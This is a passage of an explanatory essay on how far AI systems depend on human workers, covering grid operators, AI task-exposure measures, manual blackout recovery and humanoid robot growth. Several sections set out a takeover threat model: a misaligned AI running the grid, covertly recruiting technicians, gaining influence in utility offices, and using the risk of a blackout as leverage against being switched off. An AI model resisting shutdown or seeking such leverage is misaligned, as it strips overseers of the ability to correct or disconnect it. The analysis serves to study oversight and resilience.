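The Covid-19 pandemic gave grid operators a reason to plan for the loss of their control-room staff. NYISO, which runs New York State's grid, had never needed its pandemic plan in more than 20 years of operation, according to its *Grid Operators Isolated but Unified in Keeping New York Lights On* (2020). In March 2020 it asked for volunteers to live at its control centres.

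NYISO's *Keeping the Lights on in Unprecedented Times* (2026) describes the eight weeks that followed. Thirty-one grid operators, two managers, two facilities workers and two caterers moved into trailers at two sites on 23 March, after each had tested negative at a hospital. One site ran the day shift and the other the night shift. Families could visit on Thursdays but had to stay outside the gates. According to Daily Energy Insider's *In isolation, NYISO volunteers work to keep power running*, seven of the 37 were on duty at a time.

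NYISO went to this trouble because of its operators' skills. Its operations manager, Jon Sawyer, described the job in Greentech Media's *New York’s Coronavirus Threat Pushes Grid Operators to Work and Live*. Operators train for months on software that shows tens of thousands of data points from across the state, updated every six seconds. They look for abnormalities while keeping in mind the next worst thing that could happen. Many had previously run reactors on nuclear submarines or worked in air traffic control.

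Other companies took similar steps. WBUF's *National Grid Buffalo Employees Are Living at Work During COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that the utility National Grid housed about 200 control-centre employees for 30 days at a time. California's grid operator isolated its critical staff, and PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, was ready to provide food and shelter on site, according to Power Magazine.

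Several control-room operators can be absent at once. PJM's *Best practices for control centers to limit the spread of the coronavirus* recommends that if an operator catches the virus, everyone on the same shift go home immediately. In New York, one infection could have removed seven people, nearly a fifth of the team. The guidance also raises the possibility of a "dirty" control room, where operators who had tested positive but had no symptoms could keep working.

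The New York volunteers kept the grid running for nearly 20 million people, but this was a fairly easy test. Daytime demand was unusually low, although that caused high voltage. Power plants and line crews outside the gates kept working, as did the hospital and the food suppliers. A pathogen that killed most of the population would take away that support. Still, a prepared group could probably isolate itself for some weeks, so electricity might last a little longer after such an attack than the death rate alone suggests. The survivors in the control room could also cut off power to the data centres.

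However, they might not choose to do so. All 37 people in New York volunteered, and one of the operators, Scott Heinbach, recalled it as an easy choice because the job "needed to be done". People with this sense of duty are unlikely to cut the power merely because they have doubts about who is using it. Somebody would have to convince them that keeping it on was more dangerous than cutting it.

### How researchers estimate what AI could do

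Estimates of task exposure normally begin with O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. It lists about 19,000 tasks across roughly 1,000 occupations. Researchers rate each task by how much AI could help with it, then average the ratings for each occupation, with more weight on the tasks that make up more of the job:

$$E_i=\sum_j w_{ij}r_j$$

Here $r_j$ is the rating of task $j$ and $w_{ij}$ is its weight in occupation $i$. On a widely used scale by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, a task gets 1 if a large language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a technician spends 30% of the week writing reports (rated 1), 20% analysing sensor readings (rated 0.5) and 50% repairing pumps (rated 0). The technician's exposure is $0.3+0.1+0=0.4$.

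This measures what AI could do in theory. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, instead measure "observed exposure". They count a task only if AI could do it in theory and people also use Claude for it often enough at work. A task gets full weight when Claude does it automatically and half weight when Claude only assists a person.

Researchers at Microsoft worked from conversations with its chatbot Copilot. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, analysed 200,000 of them from January to September 2024. They used a language model to match each conversation to 332 work activities that recur across occupations, such as editing documents. Their score for an occupation is

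$$a_i=\sum_j \mathbf{1}[f_j\geq 0.0005]\,c_j\,s_j\,w_{ij}$$

The first factor is 1 if activity $j$ accounts for at least 0.05% of Copilot use and 0 otherwise. The others are the share of conversations in which Copilot completed the task ($c_j$), the share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity ($s_j$), and the activity's importance in the occupation ($w_{ij}$). Tomlinson and colleagues calculate this once for what users were trying to do and once for what Copilot did for them, then average the two. In the second calculation they reduce the weights to allow for physical tasks, which a chatbot can't perform.

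If Copilot completed 80% of requests for an activity, could handle a moderate part of it in half of the requests, and the activity made up 10% of a job, the activity would add $0.8\times0.5\times0.1=0.04$ to the job's score. In the 2026 revision, the group that includes power plant operators has a total score of 0.04.

| Service | Occupational group | Examples | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity and water | Plant and system operators | power plant operators, dispatchers, water treatment operators | 0.04 |
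| Electricity | Other maintenance workers | line crews | 0.10 |
| Electricity | Electrical and electronic equipment mechanics | substation technicians | 0.17 |
| Freight | Motor vehicle operators | lorry drivers | 0.13 |
| Freight | Rail transportation workers | train drivers | 0.12 |
| Freight | Water transportation workers | ships' crews | 0.09 |
| Freight | Material moving workers | forklift drivers, warehouse labourers | 0.07 |
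| Mining, oil and gas | Extraction workers | miners, drillers | 0.05 |
| Farming | Agricultural workers | crop and livestock workers | 0.06 |
| Health care | Diagnosing or treating practitioners | doctors, nurses | 0.13 |
| Health care | Health technologists and technicians | laboratory technicians, paramedics | 0.10 |
| Health care | Home health aides and nursing assistants | carers | 0.04 |
| For comparison | Computer occupations | programmers | 0.29 |
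| For comparison | Media and communication workers | writers, interpreters | 0.38 |

Each score is an average for a whole group, so the score for a single occupation may differ a lot from it. The group that includes line crews, for example, also includes general repair workers. Information Age's *Are these jobs the most at risk from AI chatbots* gives a more detailed list from the 2025 version of the study. Water treatment operators had the third-lowest score of any occupation, and operators of gas pumping stations were among the lowest 20.

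Tomlinson and colleagues warn that the scores depend strongly on the 0.05% threshold and are better for comparing occupations than as absolute amounts, so a score of 0.04 doesn't mean that AI can do 4% of a job. The labels are also noisy. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement was about 0.40 between the language model and people, and about 0.51 between people.

In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics began publishing its own *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, which combine the Anthropic and Microsoft measures with three theoretical ones and sort occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure. TechInformed counts 206 occupations in the top category, including web developers and customer service representatives. Because the Bureau first turns each measure into a ranking of occupations, AI could become much better at every job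 without any occupation changing category, as long as their order stayed the same. The categories can therefore help someone choose a career, but they are nearly useless for tracking whether society as a whole still depends on human labour.

The measures also have gaps that matter for essential services. The theoretical measures are based on AI from mid-2023 or earlier. The conversations in Microsoft's study date from 2024, and the study didn't cover robots, so it provides no evidence on whether a machine could climb a pole. As the Bureau of Labor Statistics acknowledges, all five sources treat a job as a set of independent tasks and don't account for bottlenecks.

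Weighting tasks by time spent also gives too little weight to rare but important ones. Restarting a grid after a total blackout might determine how long a city goes without water, but a dispatcher may go a whole career without doing it, except in drills. The task therefore adds almost nothing to the dispatcher's exposure, whether or not AI can do it.

### What machines already do

A job can have a low AI exposure score even when machines already do most of the work. The United States has about one power plant operator for every 10,000 people, because turbines and conventional control systems do nearly everything else. A chatbot apparently has little to add to the tasks left to operators, so plant operation is barely exposed to AI by Microsoft's measure.

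The opposite gap appears in office work, where AI could do far more than people use it for. Massenkoff and McCrory report that language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, while Claude's observed coverage was 33%. Eloundou and colleagues rate authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but Massenkoff and McCrory have never observed Claude doing it. They suggest legal restrictions, software requirements and the need for human checks as general reasons why use lags behind capability. About 30% of US workers have no observed exposure, including cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics.

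More recent figures are higher. In a survey of about 9,700 regular Claude users in Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), more than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. But the survey is weak evidence about work at a water plant, because computer and mathematical workers made up about 30% of the sample, compared with 4% of US employment, and workers in transport and construction were under-represented.

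The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects modern control rooms to automate some of the tasks of power plant operators. It also thinks some dispatchers' tasks, such as rerouting power during an outage, could be automated, but it expects the grid to keep needing dispatchers. It projects that between 2025 and 2035 the number of plant operators will fall by 5% and the number of reactor operators by 6%, while the number of dispatchers will rise by 1%. It projects that the number of line workers will grow by 7% between 2024 and 2034.

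If these projections are right, the labour constraint in electricity will barely loosen in the next ten years. But Anthropic notes that the government's occupational forecasts have mostly got the direction of change right while being little more accurate than extending past trends. They therefore wouldn't be much use for predicting a sudden change.

### The shortage of power workers

Employers are struggling to find enough people for the work that machines don't do. Burleigh (2026), in *Goldman Sachs says America’s energy sector will need 500,000 more workers*, reports Goldman Sachs's estimate that the US power and grid industry and its suppliers will need about 500,000 additional workers by 2030. The jobs often take three to four years to learn. In 2024, 45,000 people entered energy apprenticeships, and Goldman Sachs thinks closing the gap would take 65,000 a year.

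Goldman Sachs's figure of 500,000 workers is several times the number of extra tradespeople that CSIS expects the AI boom to require, but it covers the whole power industry. It is harder to reconcile with the government's projections. The Bureau's figures for plant operators, dispatchers and line crews imply a net gain of only 6,700 jobs over about ten years. Either nearly all of Goldman's workers would do other jobs, such as making transformers or wiring new buildings, or the two forecasts conflict sharply.

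The first explanation is probably most of the answer. As with data centres, building a grid takes far more people than running it, so an AI that didn't want to expand could do without most of the builders. It would still need new operators to replace those who leave, and people to train them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects about 3,400 openings a year for plant operators and dispatchers, nearly 8% of that workforce, all to replace people who leave.

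A shortage also makes secret recruitment easier to notice, since hiring 200 substation technicians would take about 1% of the national total. But unfilled jobs give honest companies a strong reason to automate.

### Restoring power by hand

Workers can also limit the damage from a successful attack. On 23 December 2015, hackers took over computers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations, cutting power to around 225,000 customers. The hackers also damaged the substations' remote-control equipment, so dispatchers couldn't close the breakers again from their desks.

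Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. Because they could do this without the control systems the attack had damaged, power was back within about six hours. The companies needed months to repair those systems and kept operating some equipment manually in the meantime.

Manual recovery needs equipment that people can operate on site, workers who know how to do it safely, and enough of those workers nearby. A shortage of workers can go unnoticed in a normal year, because remote control handles routine switching well and a smaller workforce looks like a saving. But if an attack opened the breakers at 30 substations and each visit took a crew an hour, including the drive, ten crews could restore them all in three hours, while two crews would need 15.

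Automation could help with recovery too. A grid that automatically detected an intrusion and isolated the affected equipment might never lose power. But automatic recovery and ordinary operation may well share the same network, software or supplier, in which case one attack could disable both. Workers with physical access to substations are valuable mainly because they are likely to fail for different reasons than the automated systems.

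The ability to run a grid by hand would also matter if an AI that managed the grid began to pursue goals of its own, because staff could disconnect the AI and still supply power.

### When people can't do without the AI

AI depends on people, but services can also come to depend on AI. An organisation gives a task to an AI because the AI does it better or more cheaply, its staff stop practising, and after some years the organisation can no longer return the task to people without a serious loss of service. This can happen even if the AI is neither hostile nor especially clever.

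Ordinary turnover would be enough to cause this. If a utility stopped hiring operators when it installed an AI system, and 8% of its remaining operators left each year, it would lose a third of them within five years and more than half within ten, without laying anyone off. Training replacements would then take several years, and the people best placed to teach them might have retired. Replacing radiologists would take even longer, because their training lasts more than a decade.

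If operators can run the grid without an AI, they can threaten to switch it off, and can do so as soon as it misbehaves. Otherwise, switching it off would cause a blackout, and managers who are unsure whether anything is wrong will be tempted to wait. The AI would then have the kind of leverage that workers in critical sectors have today. The industry would have reached what Cotra calls parity, the point at which losing the AI systems would slow it more than losing the people.

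Power grids already depend on software in this way, because nobody could follow New York's tens of thousands of data points by telephone. But conventional control software carries out fixed instructions, and operators still make the difficult decisions. If a system took over those decisions too, operators would have no reason to stay in practice.

Some industries can stop safely. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, mention the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden stock market fall in which automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new curbs on trading, such as automatic halts. Investors can wait an hour to sell their shares, but patients on ventilators need electricity constantly, so a grid needs a second way of operating as well as an off switch.

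The cost of maintaining human skills looks small by comparison. At the median wage of $106,730, employing all 8,600 US dispatchers costs about $920 million a year, or less than $3 per American. A country could afford to keep them all as a reserve even if machines did their daily work. But they would need regular practice at running the real grid, which carries some risk if they are less capable than the machines. Each utility would also pay the full cost of its reserve while most of the benefit went to its customers and neighbours, so utilities probably won't keep one for long unless a regulator makes them.

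### How fast safety-critical work automates

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI spreads slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous. They earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. They say safety is a major reason, because complex models are hard to test for every situation that may arise. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration, which supervises medical devices, also impose limits.

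Learning from experience is also slow when errors can cause serious harm. A program can master a board game in hours by playing against itself, but developers of self-driving cars needed over two decades because they had to improve each version before they could safely put more cars on the road. Narayanan and Kapoor expect each sector to go through a similar process, since much of the knowledge is tacit and organisations may not want to share their data. Electricity took about 40 years to raise measured productivity, because factories first had to change their layout and how they organised work.

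One of their examples is partly evidence against their argument. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is a sign that the doctor already suspects an infection. The failure is a good reason for caution, but hospitals adopted the tool before they knew about the problem, which shows that safety-critical organisations can move faster than is wise.

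Other evidence also suggests faster adoption. Over the nine months of Tomlinson and colleagues' data, the number of work activities that made up 75% of what users wanted from Copilot rose from 20 to 28. Burleigh describes a Chinese plan to spend $1 billion on about 8,500 robots to inspect and maintain the national power grid.

The wider range of Copilot uses is only weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view of safety-critical jobs, because people used Copilot mainly for information work. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that widespread use can be shallow. A survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but this use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. China's robots are better evidence against them, although buying robots to inspect a grid is very different from letting AI run it. Their view that adoption will be slow seems more likely to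 be right for plants and control rooms over the next several years. It seems weaker for the offices around them, where staff schedule repairs, order parts and write operating procedures, and where an AI could gain considerable influence without operating any equipment.

The argument also has a limited scope. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world without superintelligence, a concept they consider incoherent as usually presented, and they reject scenarios of very fast progress. Their essay therefore can't settle the disagreement with Cotra, who expects AI systems to become intelligent enough to remove many of these delays. Regulation also mostly slows companies that obey it, and a government that wanted to replace unreliable power workers could exempt itself.

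### Posts that the law keeps for people

Nuclear reactor operators have the clearest legal protection from automation in the US power industry. They need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which requires training, experience, a medical examination and a licensing exam, and then further exams every year. Federal rules also require a licensed operator at the controls whenever a reactor is running, so until those rules change, a utility can't legally leave the control room empty, however good its software becomes.

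Other licences in the industry do less to keep people in their jobs. Line workers who drive heavy trucks usually need a commercial driving licence, and dispatchers whose work could affect the grid may need certification. These rules set standards for the people who do the work but don't necessarily require a person to do it, so a utility that automates a task may need fewer licensed or certified workers.

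A reactor operator's licence is valid at only one plant, and operators who move have to qualify again. This makes a plant's crew hard to replace, even with operators from other plants. A government that had seized power could repeal the licensing rule quickly, but a new crew would still have to learn how that reactor behaves.

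## Robots, and factories that could build more of them

An AI that knew everything a substation technician knows would still need something to carry spare parts and turn bolts. Humanoid robots attract most of the attention because they could in principle use the same tools, ladders and doorways as people. So far, machines that look less human do nearly all automated physical work.

### How many humanoids there are

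Manufacturers shipped just over 22,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). Two Chinese companies, Agibot and Unitree, supplied almost three quarters of them. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) reports that Counterpoint later counted more than 16,000 for the third quarter, which took the year's total past 38,000. Counterpoint expects over 50,000 for the whole year.

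The totals depend on what counts as a humanoid. Unitree complains that Agibot counts robots with a human-looking torso on wheels, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026). The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, doesn't require a humanoid to have legs. A robot on wheels can do factory work about as well as one with legs, but it can't climb a pylon.

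Very few of these robots do work that people would otherwise be paid to do. Wang (2026), in *Humanoid robot production surges*, estimates that manufacturers made more than 20,000 in 2025 and that only about 10% went into real-world use, mostly in small trials supported by subsidies or by investors in the robot companies. *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Federation counted about 7,000 sales for industrial and professional service use that year, and that it said many of those robots went to research institutions or to companies collecting data to train AI models. Car makers were among the keenest early customers, and each was trying out a handful or a few dozen.

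According to Counterpoint, 13% of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses, together about 4,000 robots. More than 60% went to entertainment, research and data collection. A rival firm, Smart Analytics Global, says that industrial and commercial uses made up over 70% of a slightly smaller total of 19,100, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). The gap between the two estimates could be smaller than it looks if Smart Analytics counts robots hired out to dance at trade fairs as commercial. Counterpoint also describes factory and warehouse projects in the third quarter as still at the proof-of-concept stage, with most of the growth coming from parks, shops and reception desks. Agibot alone expected to have about 1,000 robots in one chain of theme parks by the end of the year.

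### How well they work

Robotics has no agreed test of how often a robot succeeds at a job it hasn't practised. People usually train a robot by steering it through a task many times by remote control, and a model then learns to imitate them. A good demonstration may therefore reveal little about how the robot would perform in different conditions. A robot that folds red T-shirts on one table may fail with another shirt or table.

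*The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 5* describes an informal test called the "Humanoid Olympic Games". In 2025 Benjie Holson, who spent eight years at Google's Everyday Robots, published a list of manipulation tasks that he judged to be beyond current systems. Within a few months, the company Physical Intelligence had demonstrated most of them using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Holson then posted a harder set, which nobody has completed. This progress is impressive, but the demonstrations only show that a robot can do a task at all. An employer also needs to know how often the robot fails and whether it can handle unfamiliar objects.

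Small failure rates add up over a long job. If a repair takes 100 steps and a robot gets each one right 99% of the time, it finishes only $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, of repairs without a mistake. At 99.9% it finishes 90%. A mistake does less harm if the robot notices it and tries again, which is why Damon Binder, the researcher behind the *Industrial Explosion* series, thinks a process that works 99.9% of the time is good enough for an intelligent controller. Today's robots often need a person to notice their mistakes. Wang observes that they struggle to work autonomously, handle several kinds of task and earn back their cost at the same time.

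Manufacturers publish very little about how long their robots run between failures, although Wang lists poor hardware endurance among the main technical obstacles. Endurance greatly affects the hourly cost of a robot. Roland Berger's *Humanoid Robots 2026* (2026), a consultancy report, projects a price of $20,000 to $30,000 for an advanced humanoid and an operating cost of about $2 an hour. Even if electricity and repairs were free, a $25,000 robot would have to work for 12,500 hours, about 17 months without a break, to bring its cost down to $2 an hour. A robot that wore out after 1,000 hours would cost $25 an hour, about what many of the workers it replaced would earn.

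How often robots break down also determines how many people a robot workforce needs. Suppose a million robots each work 8,000 hours a year, and every breakdown takes a technician two hours to fix. If each robot breaks down every 100 hours, the workforce needs about 80,000 full-time technicians, compared with 8,000 if breakdowns come every 1,000 hours. Robots could eventually repair one another, but repair is some of the hardest work to automate.

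### Machines already at work

The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counts 5 million industrial robots in operation. Factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025, about 30 times the number of humanoids made that year. Most industrial robots resemble a single arm, often bolted to the floor. Amazon also operates over a million mobile robots, which carry goods around its warehouses and move freely among the staff.

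Even so, most factories still have far more people than robots. The world's manufacturers have 152 industrial robots for every 10,000 employees, or one for every 66 people. South Korea, the most automated country, has 1,066, or about one for every nine. This is partly because a conventional robot arm repeats preprogrammed motions, and fitting it into a production line can cost several times as much as the arm. Companies therefore use arms where they make the same thing in large quantities, and use people to pick loose parts out of bins, feed the machines and handle soft or floppy items.

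Some plants carry out routine production with nobody inside. People still install, service and repair the equipment, and the plants depend on suppliers that may be much less automated.

Driverless vehicles have gone further, because a vehicle already has a body that suits its job and lacks only a driver. Mines increasingly use driverless haul trucks from Komatsu and Caterpillar. Keeping one truck running around the clock takes about five drivers, so a mine with 50 driverless trucks needs roughly 250 fewer drivers, though it still needs mechanics, tyre fitters and control room staff. Waymo's driverless taxis operate in more than ten US cities and have covered hundreds of millions of kilometres, but people still clean, charge and repair them, advise them remotely when they get stuck, and prepare maps and software for each new city. There are few public figures for the size of these crews. A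 strike by a mine's mechanics could stop the trucks as surely as a drivers' strike, but a mine owner who wanted to buy their loyalty would have far fewer people to pay.

### Bad brains or bad bodies

Cotra and Lee disagree about why humanoid robots aren't yet useful. Cotra thinks the main problem is probably their control software, as she believes it was with self-driving cars. If she is right, robots already in warehouses and laboratories could become useful soon after somebody writes better software, and manufacturers would be adding to a stock of robots that is already growing.

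Lee thinks robot bodies are a long way behind human ones too. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can apply just enough force to lift something without crushing it. He also sees a large gap between a prototype that runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repairs after a few days, and a human body that can work for decades. His favourite example is Starship, a company whose delivery robots are little more than boxes on wheels that carry lunches at four miles an hour. He visited it six years before the interview and wrote that such robots seemed about to appear everywhere. The company is now much bigger, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee suspects this is because of the engineering needed to make them reliable, the cost of the people who look after them, and thin profits, rather than any missing breakthrough.

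The roboticist Rodney Brooks makes a stronger version of the argument about hands. He says human dexterity depends on some 17,000 touch receptors in the skin of the hand, and that current training methods leave out this sense. Binder replies in *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 5* that people manage remarkably well without it. People with amputated arms farm, weld and work in construction using a hook of two rigid fingers, with almost no sense of touch, and people with numb fingertips learn to guide their hands by eye. A robot also doesn't need to grip a welding torch, because an engineer can mount the torch on its arm.

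Remote control helps show whether a robot is limited by its software or its body. If a robot can't do a job even when a person steers it, better software won't help much unless the controls are at fault. A Wall Street Journal reporter watched a remote operator use the humanoid NEO to load a dishwasher, fetch a bottle from a fridge and fold laundry. The robot was slow and clumsy, but its body could do the tasks. Nobody seems to have shown humanoids doing heavy or forceful work such as digging or using power tools. Cotra's view therefore seems right for light indoor work, and Binder thinks stronger bodies are a matter of ordinary engineering. Lee's point about repairs remains unanswered, because an hour-long demonstration can't show whether a robot will last a year.

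Lee thinks cheap, reliable robots could do most tasks even with poor hands, if people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. Cotra would like to see a graph of progress in robotic hands, and to know whether good hands are currently impossible to build or merely unprofitable. She would lengthen her forecast if general-purpose robot software stagnated for the next few years.

Lee forecasts that specialised machines will do 95% to 99% of many jobs. If the AI production chain needs 30 million people today, in line with Cotra's guess of tens of millions, automating 95% of every job would still leave a need for 1.5 million people, five times the 300,000 needed if 99% were automated.

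### How much of the work needs hands

In his series, Binder considers what would happen once companies have artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. He doesn't think current systems are close. He used O\*NET, the US database of occupational tasks, to break down the jobs that an economy devoted to building more machines would need. More than half of the work either disappears or is the kind a person could do remotely, such as paperwork and coordination. Another 6% is operating vehicles, cranes and similar machines, and 8% is reading instruments or inspecting things. The remaining third requires a body that can move and handle objects.

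Half of that manual work takes place in factories, where designers can remove most surprises. About a third is outdoors. The rest is mostly maintenance and repair, which is about 6% of all the labour and much harder to automate, because every breakdown is different and the faulty part may be at the back of a cabinet. Binder guesses that today's machines couldn't do a few per cent of the tasks, even with AGI controlling them. He is least confident about work that people do by feel in places they can't see, and about routing cables, which is so hard to automate that people still assemble nearly all car wiring by hand.

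He expects designers to get round much of this by building equipment in modules, so that a robot can pull out a faulty unit and plug in a new one, as aircraft engineers and data centres already do. This would help with new plants more than with old ones. A misaligned AI that took over today's power grid would inherit decades of equipment designed for human hands, and would have to maintain it while building the replacement.

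### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes how robots, once they can do physical work, could build factories that make more robots, so each round of growth would make the next one larger. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who wrote it, call it a rough research note. They expect AI to master office work first, because there are far more records of office work than of physical work to learn from, and because a company can run millions of copies of a new model almost at once but would need years to build millions of robots.

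Davidson and Hadshar divide the process into three stages. In the first, people do the physical work while AI systems watch through cameras and tell them how to do it better. They estimate that this could double the average worker's output and that better management could triple the average firm's. If people who had lost office jobs then doubled the manual workforce, output would rise by a factor of $2\times3\times2=12$, which they round down to about ten. According to their summary of *The Industrial Explosion*, this could take only a few years.

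The tenfold figure is probably too high. The best firms are productive partly because they employ the best workers, so multiplying the two gains counts some of the same advantage twice. A welder who works twice as fast also needs twice as much steel, which requires building more mines and furnaces. In much of the world, there are too few office workers to double the manual workforce by moving them into manual jobs.

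In the next stage, robots and other machines replace the workers. Davidson and Hadshar imagine a network of factories rather than a single robot that builds a copy of itself. The factories make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, and together they can reproduce the whole network. This would remove the labour constraint on production if the network includes everything it needs.

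The last stage is nanotechnology, meaning very small machines that can build a wide range of structures. Smaller things can generally reproduce faster. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as a plausible limit on how fast machines could double. The comparison is loose, because fruit flies eat food that other organisms have already made. A machine that started from rock and sunlight would also have to do the chemistry of making its own materials.

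### How long a robot stock takes to double

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time at the start of the robot stage in two ways. The simpler one compares the value of existing factories with what they produce in a year. US manufacturers used $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment in 2022 to add $2.6 trillion of value. (The note prints billions, evidently by mistake.) If all of that value took the form of new factories and machines, the stock would double in about

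$$\frac{5.4}{2.6}\approx 2.1\text{ years}$$

If the new machines started work as soon as they were ready, the time would fall to about 1.4 years. This figure leaves out the cost of human labour, but Davidson and Hadshar think round-the-clock operation would more than make up for that. They also think very capable AI managers could cut the time by a factor of two to four. Their final estimate is about a year or less.

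Their other method is to calculate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and matched the best workers might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year, so one that cost $100,000 would pay for itself in five months. But at that pace, companies would have to build new factories in weeks, which would be extremely expensive. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise the estimate to one to two years, then halve it because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price.

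This calculation also gives about a year, but they put less weight on it, and the appendix containing both calculations ends by suggesting "a few years". That range seems to reflect the uncertainty better than a single figure. For comparison, the world's robot stock most recently took six years to double, and the 9% growth in industrial robots in 2025 would double it in about eight.

Davidson and Hadshar also expect growth in the number of robots to accelerate. Prices usually fall as an industry gains experience, and if robots cost half as much to make, the same factories can make them twice as fast. Based on learning in other industries, they think the number of robots would have to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled.

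### Binder's estimate from US industry data

Comparing factories with their own output leaves out the mines, power plants and builders they depend on. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) includes these by using the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which cover 402 industries. It assumes that machines can do all the work but that production methods otherwise stay the same, and finds that the economy could double its physical output about once a year.

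The calculation looks for the fastest growth rate $g$ at which every industry can supply all the others:

$$x=Ax+Dx+gBx$$

Here $x$ lists the output of each industry. For each unit of output, the matrix $A$ gives the materials and services used up, $D$ gives the replacements for worn-out equipment, and $B$ gives the equipment and buildings required. In an economy with a single product, each dollar of yearly output might use up 40 cents of material, wear out 10 cents' worth of equipment and require 70 cents' worth of equipment. That leaves 50 cents of each dollar to invest, so the economy can grow at a rate of $0.5/0.7=0.71$ a year, which doubles it in $\ln 2/0.71$, or just under a year.

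A real economy grows far more slowly than Binder's machine economy because it consumes about four fifths of its output and would have no workers for extra factories. The machine economy can build its own workers, and it produces hardly anything for consumers. Its output is mostly construction, machinery and metals. Robots make up only 1.4% of that output and data centres 0.5%, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*, so the price of a robot has surprisingly little effect.

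The growth rates in Part 1 imply the following doubling times, in years. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Today's working hours | Plants staffed day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| The economy has to build robots and chips | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and energy need more equipment | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Buildings and machines take time to complete | 1.5 | 1.2 |
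| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Consumption has by far the largest effect on the doubling time. Making robots and computing ten times as expensive would lengthen it only from 1.2 years to 2.1 at today's hours. Binder thinks competition between countries and companies would keep consumption low, and estimates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months.

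These figures are for an economy already reorganised around making machines. Binder expects that, starting from today's economy, electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again, because power plants need so much equipment. He expects robot production to grow from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years.

Economists who assume full automation tend to agree with Binder. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find that growth would rise dramatically if machines could do everything involved in production. Jones and Tonetti, who assume that automation is gradual and that people still do some of the work, more slowly than machines, preliminarily estimate that faster growth would add only 4% to output by 2040 and 19% by 2060. Binder doesn't show that this assumption is wrong. An Effective Altruism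 Forum member who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, similarly complained that his work shows an industrial explosion is possible but does very little to establish how likely it is.

### From 70,000 robots to 100 million

About 70,000 humanoids will exist at the end of 2026 if manufacturers made 20,000 in 2025 and 50,000 in 2026, and if they all still work. If the stock doubles every $T$ years, it reaches $N$ robots after

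$$t=T\log_2\frac{N}{70{,}000}$$

Reaching a million robots takes 3.8 doublings, and reaching 100 million takes 10.5. The first two rows of the table use doubling times of one and two years, and the other rows change one more assumption.

| Assumption | Years to 1 million | Years to 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every year | 3.8 | 10.5 |
| Doubling every two years | 7.7 | 21.0 |
| Every year at first, with the growth rate doubling after each three doublings | 3.4 | 5.4 |
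| Every year, but only 7,000 of today's robots count | 7.2 | 13.8 |

The doubling time matters most over a long period. If $T$ is a year longer than assumed, reaching 100 million robots takes more than ten years longer, whereas starting with a tenth of the assumed number adds only 3.3 doublings. Whether today's humanoids are good enough to count is therefore less important than it sounds, unless none of them are. Acceleration hardly affects the date for a million robots but halves the time to 100 million, and it is also the assumption with the least evidence from robotics.

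Market forecasts are fairly close to the first two rows. Doubling every year would add 560,000 robots in 2030. For that year, Smart Analytics Global forecasts half a million shipments and Bank of America forecasts 1.2 million. Doubling every two years would add about 460,000 in 2035, when Wang expects shipments of over 700,000 for real-world use. But these forecasts are for sales to ordinary companies, from factories that people build and help to run, so rapid growth in robot numbers over the next few years wouldn't be evidence that robots had begun to reproduce themselves.

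Breakdowns could slow this growth too. If each robot lasted two years, factories that wanted to keep the stock doubling every year would have to make a third more robots than if none broke down. To keep it doubling every two years, they would have to make twice as many as they would without breakdowns, because a larger share of the stock would be old.

A hundred million robots that each did a person's work would outnumber the tens of millions of people in Cotra's guess, but they wouldn't necessarily be able to replace those people. Robots that can only stack boxes can't help fix a faulty lithography machine, however many there are.

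### Materials and energy

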